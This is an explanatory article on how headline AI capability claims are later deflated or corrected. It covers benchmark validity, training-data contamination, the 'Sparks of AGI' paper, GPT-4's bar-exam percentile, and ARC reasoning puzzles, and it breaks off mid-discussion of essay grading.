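# Deflationary follow-ups to headline AI capability claims

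## What capability claims and deflationary follow-ups are

A headline capability claim is a widely repeated statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something, such as translate as well as a professional or diagnose better than a doctor. It usually condenses a paper or company announcement into a single line. A deflationary follow-up is later work arguing that the claim was overstated, misinterpreted, too general or not new. Some follow-ups have needed correction themselves.

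Overclaiming means saying more about a system's ability than the evidence supports. Underclaiming means saying less than the evidence supports, or presenting a system's limits as wider than anyone has shown. The researcher Samuel Bowman has argued that underclaiming has its own dangers. A good follow-up corrects an overclaim without underclaiming.

### The basic vocabulary

Most of these claims concern language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. Software splits the user's text, called the prompt, into tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI estimates in its help page *Understanding and counting tokens* that a token averages about four characters of English. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, software picks one and adds it to the end of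 the text, and the process repeats. A reasoning model works the same way, but its developers have trained it to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the model from the product people use, which may also include standing instructions, safety filters, a search engine and other tools. These additions can determine the result of a test. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, time and attempts that testers use to draw out an ability. Poor elicitation makes a system look weaker than it is.

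A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, or metric, that turns a system's outputs into a score. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) analyze a popular benchmark called GSM8K. The ability of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match. An answer counts only if it agrees exactly with the answer key. Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so the scores measure it only to the extent that the word problems are a good stand-in for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

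Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a reader often cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. Scoring faults can also hide an ability as well as exaggerate one. One benchmark in Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) had "$5" in its answer key, and its grader rejected "$5.00" and "5 dollars". In another example from the same research, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after researchers fixed the benchmark.

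Contamination is the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally when the data include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its questions. Some practitioners also train on the questions deliberately to rank higher on a leaderboard. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases and translations as contamination too, so a search of the training data for exact copies cannot rule it out.

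Much of the evidence for and against capability claims first appears in preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before or without peer review. Moderators at the hosting sites screen submissions for topic and basic scholarly standards but do not peer-review them. Researchers can also post revised versions, so a claim and its critique may refer to slightly different versions of the text.

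### How the cycle runs

A capability claim starts with a result, and increasingly that result comes from the company selling the system. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes a shift from peer-reviewed literature to press releases and company blog posts, where developers highlight scores on benchmarks they have selected. The scores may be accurate, but the company chose which ones to highlight.

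As a long paper is condensed into an abstract, then a title, then a post, the conditions on its claims tend to drop out first. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the eight, the discussion was the most cautious part. A single model did all the rating and a single publisher owns all the journals, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

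Papers that evaluate language models often state their conclusions in terms of "AI" as a category instead of the particular models tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 of these papers and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts did this.

The next stage is repetition, and the best evidence about it comes from health news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in a replication with almost the same title, report that the earlier work found exaggeration in the news was strongly associated with similar exaggeration in the press release, and that exaggerated releases did not appear to attract more coverage.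 If AI news works the same way, much of the inflation happens before any journalist is involved. Chatbots may now add more exaggeration, because AI summaries of research can state a finding more broadly than the original text supports (*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, 2025), as scientists and science reporters frequently do.

Re-examination is slower and reaches fewer people. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 psychology papers whose findings other researchers had failed to reproduce. Publishing the failure was associated with an average fall in citations of only 14%. AI papers age faster than psychology papers, so the figure may not carry over, but it suggests that papers can still be widely cited after they are refuted.

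When a re-examination does get wide attention, it does so as a counter-headline, which loses detail just as the original headline did. Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads both adjusts their view of AI to match. Everyone involved has acted reasonably, but neither the abstract's conclusion nor the headline names the model that was tested.

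Deflationary claims are often corrected in turn. In August 2025, for example, news outlets reported a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as showing that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Forbes, Axios, Harvard Business Review and dozens of others repeated the figure, which concerned business results more than capability. The podcaster Rob Wiblin says it contributed to a fall in technology shares, but he calls the study "incredibly weak" and says the headline described it incorrectly. In other cases, the critics were right about the old model, but a newer one changes the answer.

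### Five things a follow-up can deflate

People who call a claim "debunked" often don't say which part of it was wrong. It may be the number, as when a runner announces a personal best over ten kilometres and somebody then measures the course and finds it 300 metres short. The runner is still fast, but not as fast as the time suggested.

A follow-up can also leave the reported number intact but show that it was misinterpreted. For example, a café might be full every lunchtime because it is the only one within walking distance of a large office. A visitor could count the customers correctly but mistakenly take the count as evidence that the food is excellent.

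A claim can also be questioned on its generality, its novelty or the quality of its evidence. Someone who drives faultlessly around a quiet village has not shown that they can cope with a city at rush hour. A commuter who discovers a shortcut to the station may learn that local bus drivers have used it for years, though it still works just as well. If a friend recommends a herbal tea because one cold cleared up in three days, the tea might help, but one cold is too little evidence to tell.

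These follow-ups have different implications for the claimed ability. Correcting a number usually shows that the ability is smaller than reported. Disputing the novelty can remove the reason for excitement without casting doubt on the ability itself. Disputing the evidence leaves open whether the system has the ability, though readers very often conclude that it doesn't.

Disputes about interpretation and generality are the hardest to follow because one sentence can contain several unstated inferences. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that getting from a benchmark result to a consequential claim usually takes several steps, each of which needs its own evidence. The system, people, outcome or conditions may change between studies. In Reynolds's legal-research case, a benchmark result and a study of real use can both be sound and still not combine into a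 single argument.

### Why an inflated claim is not an absent ability

In 2018 researchers claimed that machine translation had reached parity with human translation, and critics showed that the experimental set-up was inappropriate. Yet *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) says the parity claim "looks much more reasonable in 2025". A critic who shows that a capability claim was inflated still needs separate evidence to conclude that the system lacks the ability.

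Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the way that capacity shows itself on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why passing or failing one test does not establish whether a model has a capacity. A model may fail because of the prompt's format, and comparisons with people can be unfair when the people get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither.

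Language models are known for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that this is closer to a perceptual limitation than a cognitive one, and that it doesn't support strong conclusions about the model's reasoning. A defender could abuse this distinction to excuse every failure by claiming that the model has a hidden competence. Asking for conditions under which the ability does appear guards against this.

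Sometimes later work finds those conditions. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. A follow-up trial kept the same cases and scoring but had the doctor and the AI each make an independent assessment, after which the AI wrote a synthesis. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. "AI barely helps doctors diagnose" would have been a fair summary of the first trial, but it would have understated how much the same model could help doctors under a different procedure.

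Gringras and Salahshoor scored the models in their sample on an index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper had tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap is growing by roughly four points a year. Among the 746 papers that give a test date, however, the median gap is only 3.52 points. Either the larger figure depends on estimated dates, or researchers who report their test dates also tend to pick newer models. Either way, a result for one model at one date is weak evidence of whether its successors would succeed or fail. As Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", and only a fresh test can show what the newer model can do.

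Expert consensus also goes out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence published before December 2025, included a table of tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform, such as solving mathematics problems that require novel insight. Before the end of 2026, AI systems had solved open mathematics problems that people had failed to solve for generations. The table described one point in time, a limit its authors acknowledge for all such reviews, and would have been badly wrong as a forecast.

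### Why safety work needs both errors caught

According to *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024), inflated claims expose the public to harmful technology, artificially limit which research people pursue, and lead to misguided policy. If people who work on AI safety raise an alarm over a demonstration that is later discredited, they also lose credibility that they will want when they have a sounder warning to give.

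The harm from missing an ability is harder to notice, because people don't prepare for a risk they believe is impossible. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is difficult to establish with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous, because performance depends heavily on the test examples and the prompt. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks useless or even harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave a society exposed. Overclaiming biases this decision toward acting early, and underclaiming biases it toward waiting.

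The checks below run from the wording of a claim to its consequences.

| Check | Question it answers | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the claim | What exactly did the researchers assert, about which system and under what conditions? | "Sparks of AGI" |
| Check the comparison group | Better than whom? | GPT-4 and the bar exam |
| Check the scoring rule | Would another reasonable metric give the same picture? | Emergent abilities |
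| Alter the questions | Does the success survive small changes? | Theory of mind |
| Check for novelty | Had somebody already found the result? | The Erdős problems |
| Check the critique | Does the follow-up meet the standard it applies to others? | Studies that said models cannot reason |
| Check claims about danger | Does the test result carry over to harm in the world? | Biology, hacking and automated AI research |

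## Establishing exactly what was claimed: "Sparks of AGI"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for a machine that can do the full range of human mental work. In March 2023, the month OpenAI announced GPT-4, fourteen Microsoft researchers, including Bubeck and Chandrasekaran, posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page preprint about an early version of the model. The paper makes several claims, some much stronger than others, so anyone judging it has to decide which claim they are judging.

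### The title, the abstract and the definition

The title is the least informative part of the paper, because nobody can test for a "spark" of AGI. Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, and Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, weren't sure how to describe the system's behavior. They settled on "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination, according to a New York Times story reprinted in Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*.

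In the abstract, Bubeck and colleagues are more specific. They contend that GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's PaLM belong to a new group of language models that show more general intelligence than earlier ones. A critic can check that by comparing GPT-4 with older models. They also report that GPT-4 solves novel and difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, and that its performance on all of them is "strikingly close to human-level". Checking the comparison with humans requires scores from people on the same tasks.

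In its best-known sentence, "Sparks of AGI" says that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The sentence has three hedges. A critic who shows that GPT-4 is not AGI hasn't contradicted it, because Bubeck and colleagues already call the system incomplete. To refute it as written, the critic would have to show that no reasonable person could view GPT-4 that way. That is close to impossible, which also makes the claim rather uninformative.

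"Sparks of AGI" uses a 1994 definition of intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning from experience. AGI, in the wording quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), means having such broad capabilities at or above human level. Bubeck said at the time that GPT-4 was bad at planning and mostly lacked the ability to learn from experience. On Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast (2023), he called it "lowercase" AGI because it forgot everything between sessions and nobody could easily teach it a new concept. GPT-4 therefore did not meet the paper's own definition, and "Sparks of AGI" did not claim that it did.

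The claim became stronger outside the paper. On the podcast, Bubeck called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding" and compared its prose to that of some of the best authors. Neither statement is in the abstract. The newspaper headline described Microsoft as announcing "signs of human reasoning", although Bubeck had said on the podcast that GPT-4's intelligence was "clearly not human-like". Anyone debunking the headline would be arguing against a position the lead author had already rejected.

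### The evidence and the admitted limits

Most of the evidence is demonstrations that the team chose. In the best-known one, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for making diagrams in mathematical documents. The drawing was crude but had a horn, a tail and legs in sensible places. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, so he concluded that the model had not copied it and must have some concept of a unicorn.

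A second version of the test is better evidence, because a memorized unicorn would not have been enough to pass it. The team deleted the lines of code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again. GPT-4 did so, which required working out from the code alone which shapes made up the head.

Other demonstrations included a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a program to estimate someone's risk of diabetes, and a plan for stacking a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 also took mock interviews for software engineering jobs, and outscored every human user of the practice site on the Amazon one. Bubeck warned that a headline about Amazon hiring GPT-4 would be misleading, because the interview's designers assumed things that are true of any human applicant, such as being able to remember the previous day's work.

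Bubeck preferred demonstrations to benchmarks because existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 and their questions might have been in its training data. Google had put a secret code into its BIG-bench test suite so that people could detect whether a model had trained on it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. These are good reasons, but a benchmark score counts failures along with successes. With a set of chosen examples, readers can't tell how many others the team tried, or whether a second attempt at the same prompt would have worked.

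In its introduction, "Sparks of AGI" describes its approach as subjective and informal and concedes that it may fall short of the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, cited this passage in criticizing the paper, though the paper had disclosed the weakness itself.

"Sparks of AGI" also devotes a section to failures of planning. Bubeck's favorite example starts from a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27. The user asks GPT-4 to change one digit so that the total changes in a specified way. A person would try a few digits and check the results. GPT-4 picked one more or less at random, got it wrong, and then made more errors in justifying the first.

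GPT-4 was also unreliable at ordinary arithmetic, though it improved a great deal when the prompt told it to write down its intermediate steps. Its accuracy on sums of two products then rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200. Bubeck and colleagues took the need for written steps as a sign that the model could not plan ahead. Another explanation is that the model could do its working only in the text it was writing, and the later success of reasoning models suggests that this explanation is better.

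### The objections and the best replies

The day after the paper came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a press release "masquerading as science". His first complaint was that "early version of AGI" had no fixed meaning, and he asked whether a calculator, Siri or the simple 1960s chatbot Eliza would count. He was right about the phrase, because the paper defines a finished AGI without specifying how much of the definition a system must satisfy to be an early one. A defender can still answer that a calculator does one thing while the paper emphasizes breadth, and that the paper's definition would exclude all three examples. Marcus's complaint also doesn't affect the more modest claim that GPT-4 was more general than its predecessors.

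Outsiders also could not use the system that Microsoft's researchers had tested, an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Anyone could try the same prompts on the public version, but a failure there would have proved little, because Microsoft could blame the difference between versions. "Sparks of AGI" states in its abstract which version was used, and there are decent reasons not to hand out a model that has had no safety training, but neither point makes the results easier to check.

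Marcus's most serious objection was that OpenAI had not disclosed the training data. Without it, he argued, nobody could tell whether GPT-4 was reasoning about a problem or remembering it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had told him that OpenAI was also adding users' experiments to its training data, so a good new test question might be spoiled after its first use. Bubeck accepted that this was a problem and had invented new tasks because of it, but he couldn't search the training data either to confirm that they were new. Still, Marcus overstated his case when he said that the claim could not be seriously tested, because even testers who can't see the data can use problems written after it was collected.

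Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Sap saw the paper as an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". That investment gives readers good reason to wonder which demonstrations the team left out, but GPT-4 did draw the unicorn. The authors also published GPT-4's failures, and Marcus cited their own acknowledgment when he wrote that it had not solved planning.

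Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the New York Times that treating AI and humans as contestants in "some sort of game show competition" is the wrong way to think about these systems. She may well be right, but "Sparks of AGI" already makes that comparison by claiming near-human performance, and later researchers could at least test the claim.

### Old contest problems and new ones

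GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The programmer Horace He tested the public GPT-4 on twenty easy, dated problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor followed this up in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a 2023 post in the AI Snake Oil newsletter. They tried easy contest problems from different points in 2021 and found that GPT-4 could regularly solve those from before September 5 but none from after September 12. Contest problems don't become much harder within a week, so memorization is the obvious explanation. GPT-4 had no internet access, but when they entered only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, with the round number off by one.

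Larger studies support the results of these small, quick tests. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) reports that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 did markedly worse on problems released after September 2021. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) found that GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but only if the problems were older than the training cutoff. If the widely shared problems had simply been easier, the advantage should have continued after the cutoff.

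This finding makes "superhuman at coding" very hard to defend, at least for the version of GPT-4 the public could use, and it shows that the contamination Marcus worried about was real. It doesn't show that OpenAI's published Codeforces result was inflated, because that result used recent problems and GPT-4 did very poorly on them. It also doesn't weaken the evidence from the edited unicorn.

The failure on new problems has not lasted. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports on an AI system entered in the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the leading programming contest for school students, while the contest was running. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12.

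The problems were new, so memorization can't explain the result. But the entrant was a system built for this competition, and the model was only one part of it. Ginsburg's team had also developed a procedure for generating, evaluating and refining many candidate solutions. On the 2025 problems, extra training raised the score of a smaller model from the same project from 130 points to 291, and adding the procedure raised it to 468. The Olympiad result is much better evidence than a chosen demonstration, but it supports a much narrower claim than the one in "Sparks".

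### Puzzles that people find easy

Contest problems are hard for almost everyone, but a second group of tests checked whether GPT-4 could do things that most people find simple. These tests are derived from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

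Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, wrote an easier set of puzzles organized around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles and each puzzle has three test grids, for 480 grids in all. They reasoned that a solver who grasps "inside" should be able to apply it in many different settings. The team recruited 415 people online, who each tried about 17 grids and got 91% right on average. GPT-4 got 19% or 25%, depending on a setting that controls the randomness of its answers.

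The gap was partly due to a bare prompt. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, added fuller instructions and a worked example, and GPT-4's score rose to 33%. On the 48 simplest grids it scored 69%, against 95% for people. The comparison still looked unfair, since people saw pictures and GPT-4 saw rows of numbers, so the team gave those 48 grids as images to GPT-4V, the version of the model that could process images. It scored 25% at best. This may reflect a failure of perception rather than reasoning, as with the letters in "strawberry", because GPT-4V could not reliably transcribe the grids.

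By 2025 the leading models had caught up, at least in text. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on the same 480 grids, and OpenAI's o3 did best.

| Test | System and format | Attempts allowed | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | GPT-4, text | 3 | 33% | 91% |
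| Beger and colleagues | o3, text | 1 | 77.1% | 73.0% |
| Beger and colleagues | o3, images, with Python | 1 | 29.2% | 73.0% |

Both human scores come from the same original study, but one allows three attempts at each puzzle and the other only one. Comparing o3's 77.1% with the older human figure would suggest that o3 was still well behind people, when on equal terms it was slightly ahead.

Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer. When o3 worked from text and could run Python code, about 27% of its correct answers rested on rules that were wrong or that the puzzle's designers had not intended, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number standing for their color, although those numbers were arbitrary labels. With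 images, o3 stated the intended rule on 40% of the grids but produced the right answer on only 29.2%. Accuracy therefore overstated o3's grasp of the concepts in text and understated it in images. The comparison with people is less certain, because about 19% of their rules for correct answers were too unclear to classify, and nobody knows what rules people would give if they saw numbers instead of pictures.

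The original ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right but solved all ten on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The team deliberately tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and not the leading commercial ones.

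Those commercial models now score close to the maximum on Chollet's own tests. In November 2026, the leaderboard kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the harder second version. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the average person in the second version's human trials scored 53% or less.

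The third version puts the solver into small games without explaining the rules or the goal, and GPT-6.2 is listed at 100%. This score also depends on the test conditions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 reached it with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, which preserves a model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that an earlier model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it had to keep its own written notes, and 99.9% with the adapter. ARC Prize adds that it is not claiming the model is AGI.

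### How the claim looks now

Two and a half years after "Sparks", a large group of researchers, including Marcus, tried to supply the standard he had found missing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people, and weights them equally. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

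GPT-4's points came mainly from general knowledge, reading and writing. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which matches Bubeck's own account of what GPT-4 lacked. GPT-4 also scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning. That category includes planning, where Bubeck and colleagues had reported failure, and theory of mind (working out what other people are thinking), where they had reported success.

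The totals depend heavily on how one combines the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets an outstanding ability make up for one that is completely absent. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores together instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have scored zero. A reader can take GPT-4's 27% as a sign of how far it had come or how far it had to go, and the score gives no basis for choosing between the two.

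These results affect the abstract's claims differently. The claim that GPT-4 was more general than earlier models has held up well. "Strikingly close to human-level" may have been fair for the tasks the team picked, but it did not extend to simple grid puzzles or new contest problems. The claim that GPT-4 was an "early version of AGI" is no easier to refute than it was in 2023, though anyone who uses the phrase can now specify what fraction of AGI they mean.

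On the Microsoft Research podcast, Bubeck said that the clearest test of intelligence would be to prove theorems that people could not, which GPT-4 was unable to do. He imagined a successor proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof found with the company's model Claude. Bubeck's guess about where the technology was going was therefore better than his critics might have expected, but the proof is not evidence of what GPT-4 could do in March 2023.

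People still disagree in 2026 about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Hendrycks and colleagues require a full set of adult mental abilities, including memory, and exclude physical skills and economic value. A system could meet one definition and not the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore recommends settling the definition before arguing about whether a system meets it, and disclosing choices such as how much each ability counts. A predicted date for AGI means very little without a settled definition and those disclosures.

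### Questions to ask of a broad claim

- Which sentence is the claim? Copy out the strongest one in the abstract with its hedges intact, and judge that one.
- What result would have counted against it? If the researchers can't name one, they are offering an interpretation, and the evidence has to be judged separately.
- Which version of the system did they test, with what tools and how many attempts? Can anyone else use it?
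- Who picked the examples, and how many did they try before choosing these?
- Are the tasks newer than the training data? If nobody knows, has anyone changed the task in a way that memory wouldn't help with, as the team did with the unicorn's horn?
- How did people do under the same conditions, including the same number of attempts?
- Where do the researchers say the system fails, and is that ability part of their own definition?
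- Is the quotation from the paper, or from an interview about it?

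## Checking the comparison group: GPT-4 and the bar exam

"Sparks of AGI" called GPT-4's performance close to human-level without specifying which humans. OpenAI made a more exact comparison on its March 2023 launch page, *GPT-4*, where it reported that the model passed a simulated bar exam with "a score around the top 10% of test takers". The bar exam is the test that law graduates in most of the United States must pass to practice law. The claim that GPT-4 passed has held up well, but the top 10% figure depends on the reference group, the people whose scores are used for comparison.

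### Where the top 10% came from

The Uniform Bar Exam takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The rest come from six essay questions and two longer writing tasks based on supplied documents. Most states that use the exam pass anyone who scores 270.

Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, report a total score of 297 for GPT-4, with 157 for multiple choice and 140 for writing. OpenAI reported 298. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Casetext, a company that sold legal AI products. The first draft, from March 2023, was about the score and mentioned percentiles only in passing. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, quotes the relevant footnote, where the team consulted an online percentile chart and found GPT-4's combined score "approaching the 90th percentile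 of test-takers".

OpenAI put that figure on its website and in its technical report. The report lists sources for its percentiles on other exams but not for this one, and describes its percentiles in general as conservative. The day after the launch, Katz's university, Illinois Tech, issued a press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), which moved the 90th percentile into the main text and attached it to a score of 75%, GPT-4's accuracy on the multiple-choice half alone. Even an article in the bar examiners' own magazine, Oranje's *AI and the Bar Exam*, treated the percentile as a multiple-choice result. Oranje was unimpressed for a different reason, "surprised and disappointed that it could not get a perfect score".

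There are no official percentiles for scores on the Uniform Bar Exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, does not publish the distribution of total scores. States generally publish only pass rates, because a license depends on passing, not on rank. Illinois once published percentile charts, but they were for its own similar exam, and it stopped when it adopted the uniform exam in July 2019. Every percentile given for GPT-4 is therefore an estimate, including the corrections to the original figure.

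### Four groups, four percentiles

The chart behind the footnote came from Illinois's February 2019 exam. Most law graduates first take the bar in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In February 2021, 426 of Illinois's 710 examinees were repeating the exam. Repeaters score much lower, so the median score on the Illinois charts is about 264 in February and 282 in July. A total of 298 therefore looks outstanding among February examinees but only good among July examinees.

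Martínez compared GPT-4 with July examinees, then with people taking the exam for the first time, then with those who passed.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February examinees, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July examinees, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time examinees | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time examinees who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

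Each row compares the same GPT-4 answers with a different group of examinees. The columns also differ a lot, because GPT-4 did much better on multiple-choice questions than on written ones. Its improvement over GPT-3.5 is still large among first-time examinees. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of that group, so GPT-4 gained about 60 percentile points in one generation.

### How the calculation works

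The first two rows come from the Illinois charts, but Martínez had to calculate the other two. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is defined by just an average and a standard deviation (how widely scores spread around the average).

The NCBE reports that first-time examinees average 143.8 on multiple choice. It also scales the written half to match, so Martínez doubled the figure to get an average total of 287.6. He worked backward from New York's pass mark and pass rate to get the standard deviation. He doesn't print the result, but his percentile table implies it. A score of 270 is at the 31st percentile in the table, which on a bell curve is about half a standard deviation below the average. Since 270 is 17.6 points below 287.6, the standard deviation must be about 35.

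GPT-4's distance above the average, counted in standard deviations, is then:

z = (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30

About 62% of a bell curve lies below that point, hence the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, or about 31% of first-time examinees. That leaves 69%. The people who passed with a lower score than GPT-4's are the 62% below it minus the 31% who failed:

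(0.62 − 0.31) / 0.69 ≈ 0.45

Martínez gives this last figure as about 48th in the abstract and the discussion but 45th in the results and the tables. The arithmetic supports 45th. The abstract of his earlier working paper, Martínez (2023), already had 48th, and he later changed how he estimated the standard deviation, so the 48 is probably left over from that version.

The difference hardly matters, because the assumptions introduce more uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 30 or 40 instead of 35, GPT-4 stays between the 60th and 64th percentiles among first-time examinees, but its percentile among those who passed ranges from about the 41st to the 49th. The 15th-percentile estimate for writing is even less certain. Martínez calculated it by treating everyone who scored below 135 on the written half as having failed the whole exam, while conceding that this assumption is implausible.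 Some of them would have passed because of their multiple-choice scores, and counting them among those who passed would raise GPT-4's rank somewhat.

### What survived re-examination

Martínez also reran GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions and closely replicated the original score. GPT-4 averaged 75.6% over his 50 runs, compared with 75.7% over the 18 runs by Katz and colleagues.

He then varied the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given sample questions, worked answers and a clear format. This is the least quoted part of the paper, and it favors GPT-4, because it means the original test understated what the model could do. On multiple choice alone, the better prompt moves GPT-4 from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among people who passed, as large an effect as many changes of reference group. If the written score stayed at 140, the better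 prompt would raise the total to about 304, which is about the 54th percentile of those who passed by the calculation above, instead of the 45th.

Memorized questions are less of a concern here than they were with the programming contests. OpenAI searched its training data for the bar questions on behalf of Katz and colleagues and found none, though outsiders can't verify that.

The score on the written half is much less secure. In a real exam, trained graders use a detailed scoring guide for each question, and they first all grade the same 30 anonymous essays to make sure they are applying the same standard. Katz and colleagues instead had two co-authors, a law professor and a practicing attorney, agree on scores by comparing GPT-4's work with "representative good answers" that state bars publish. Nobody knows what scores those answers received. The two graders knew they were reading a machine's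 work, but they also sent samples to outside lawyers who didn't know, and those lawyers gave equal or higher scores. Unlike human examinees, GPT-4 received each essay question one part at a time and lightly reworded, which made its answers more detailed.

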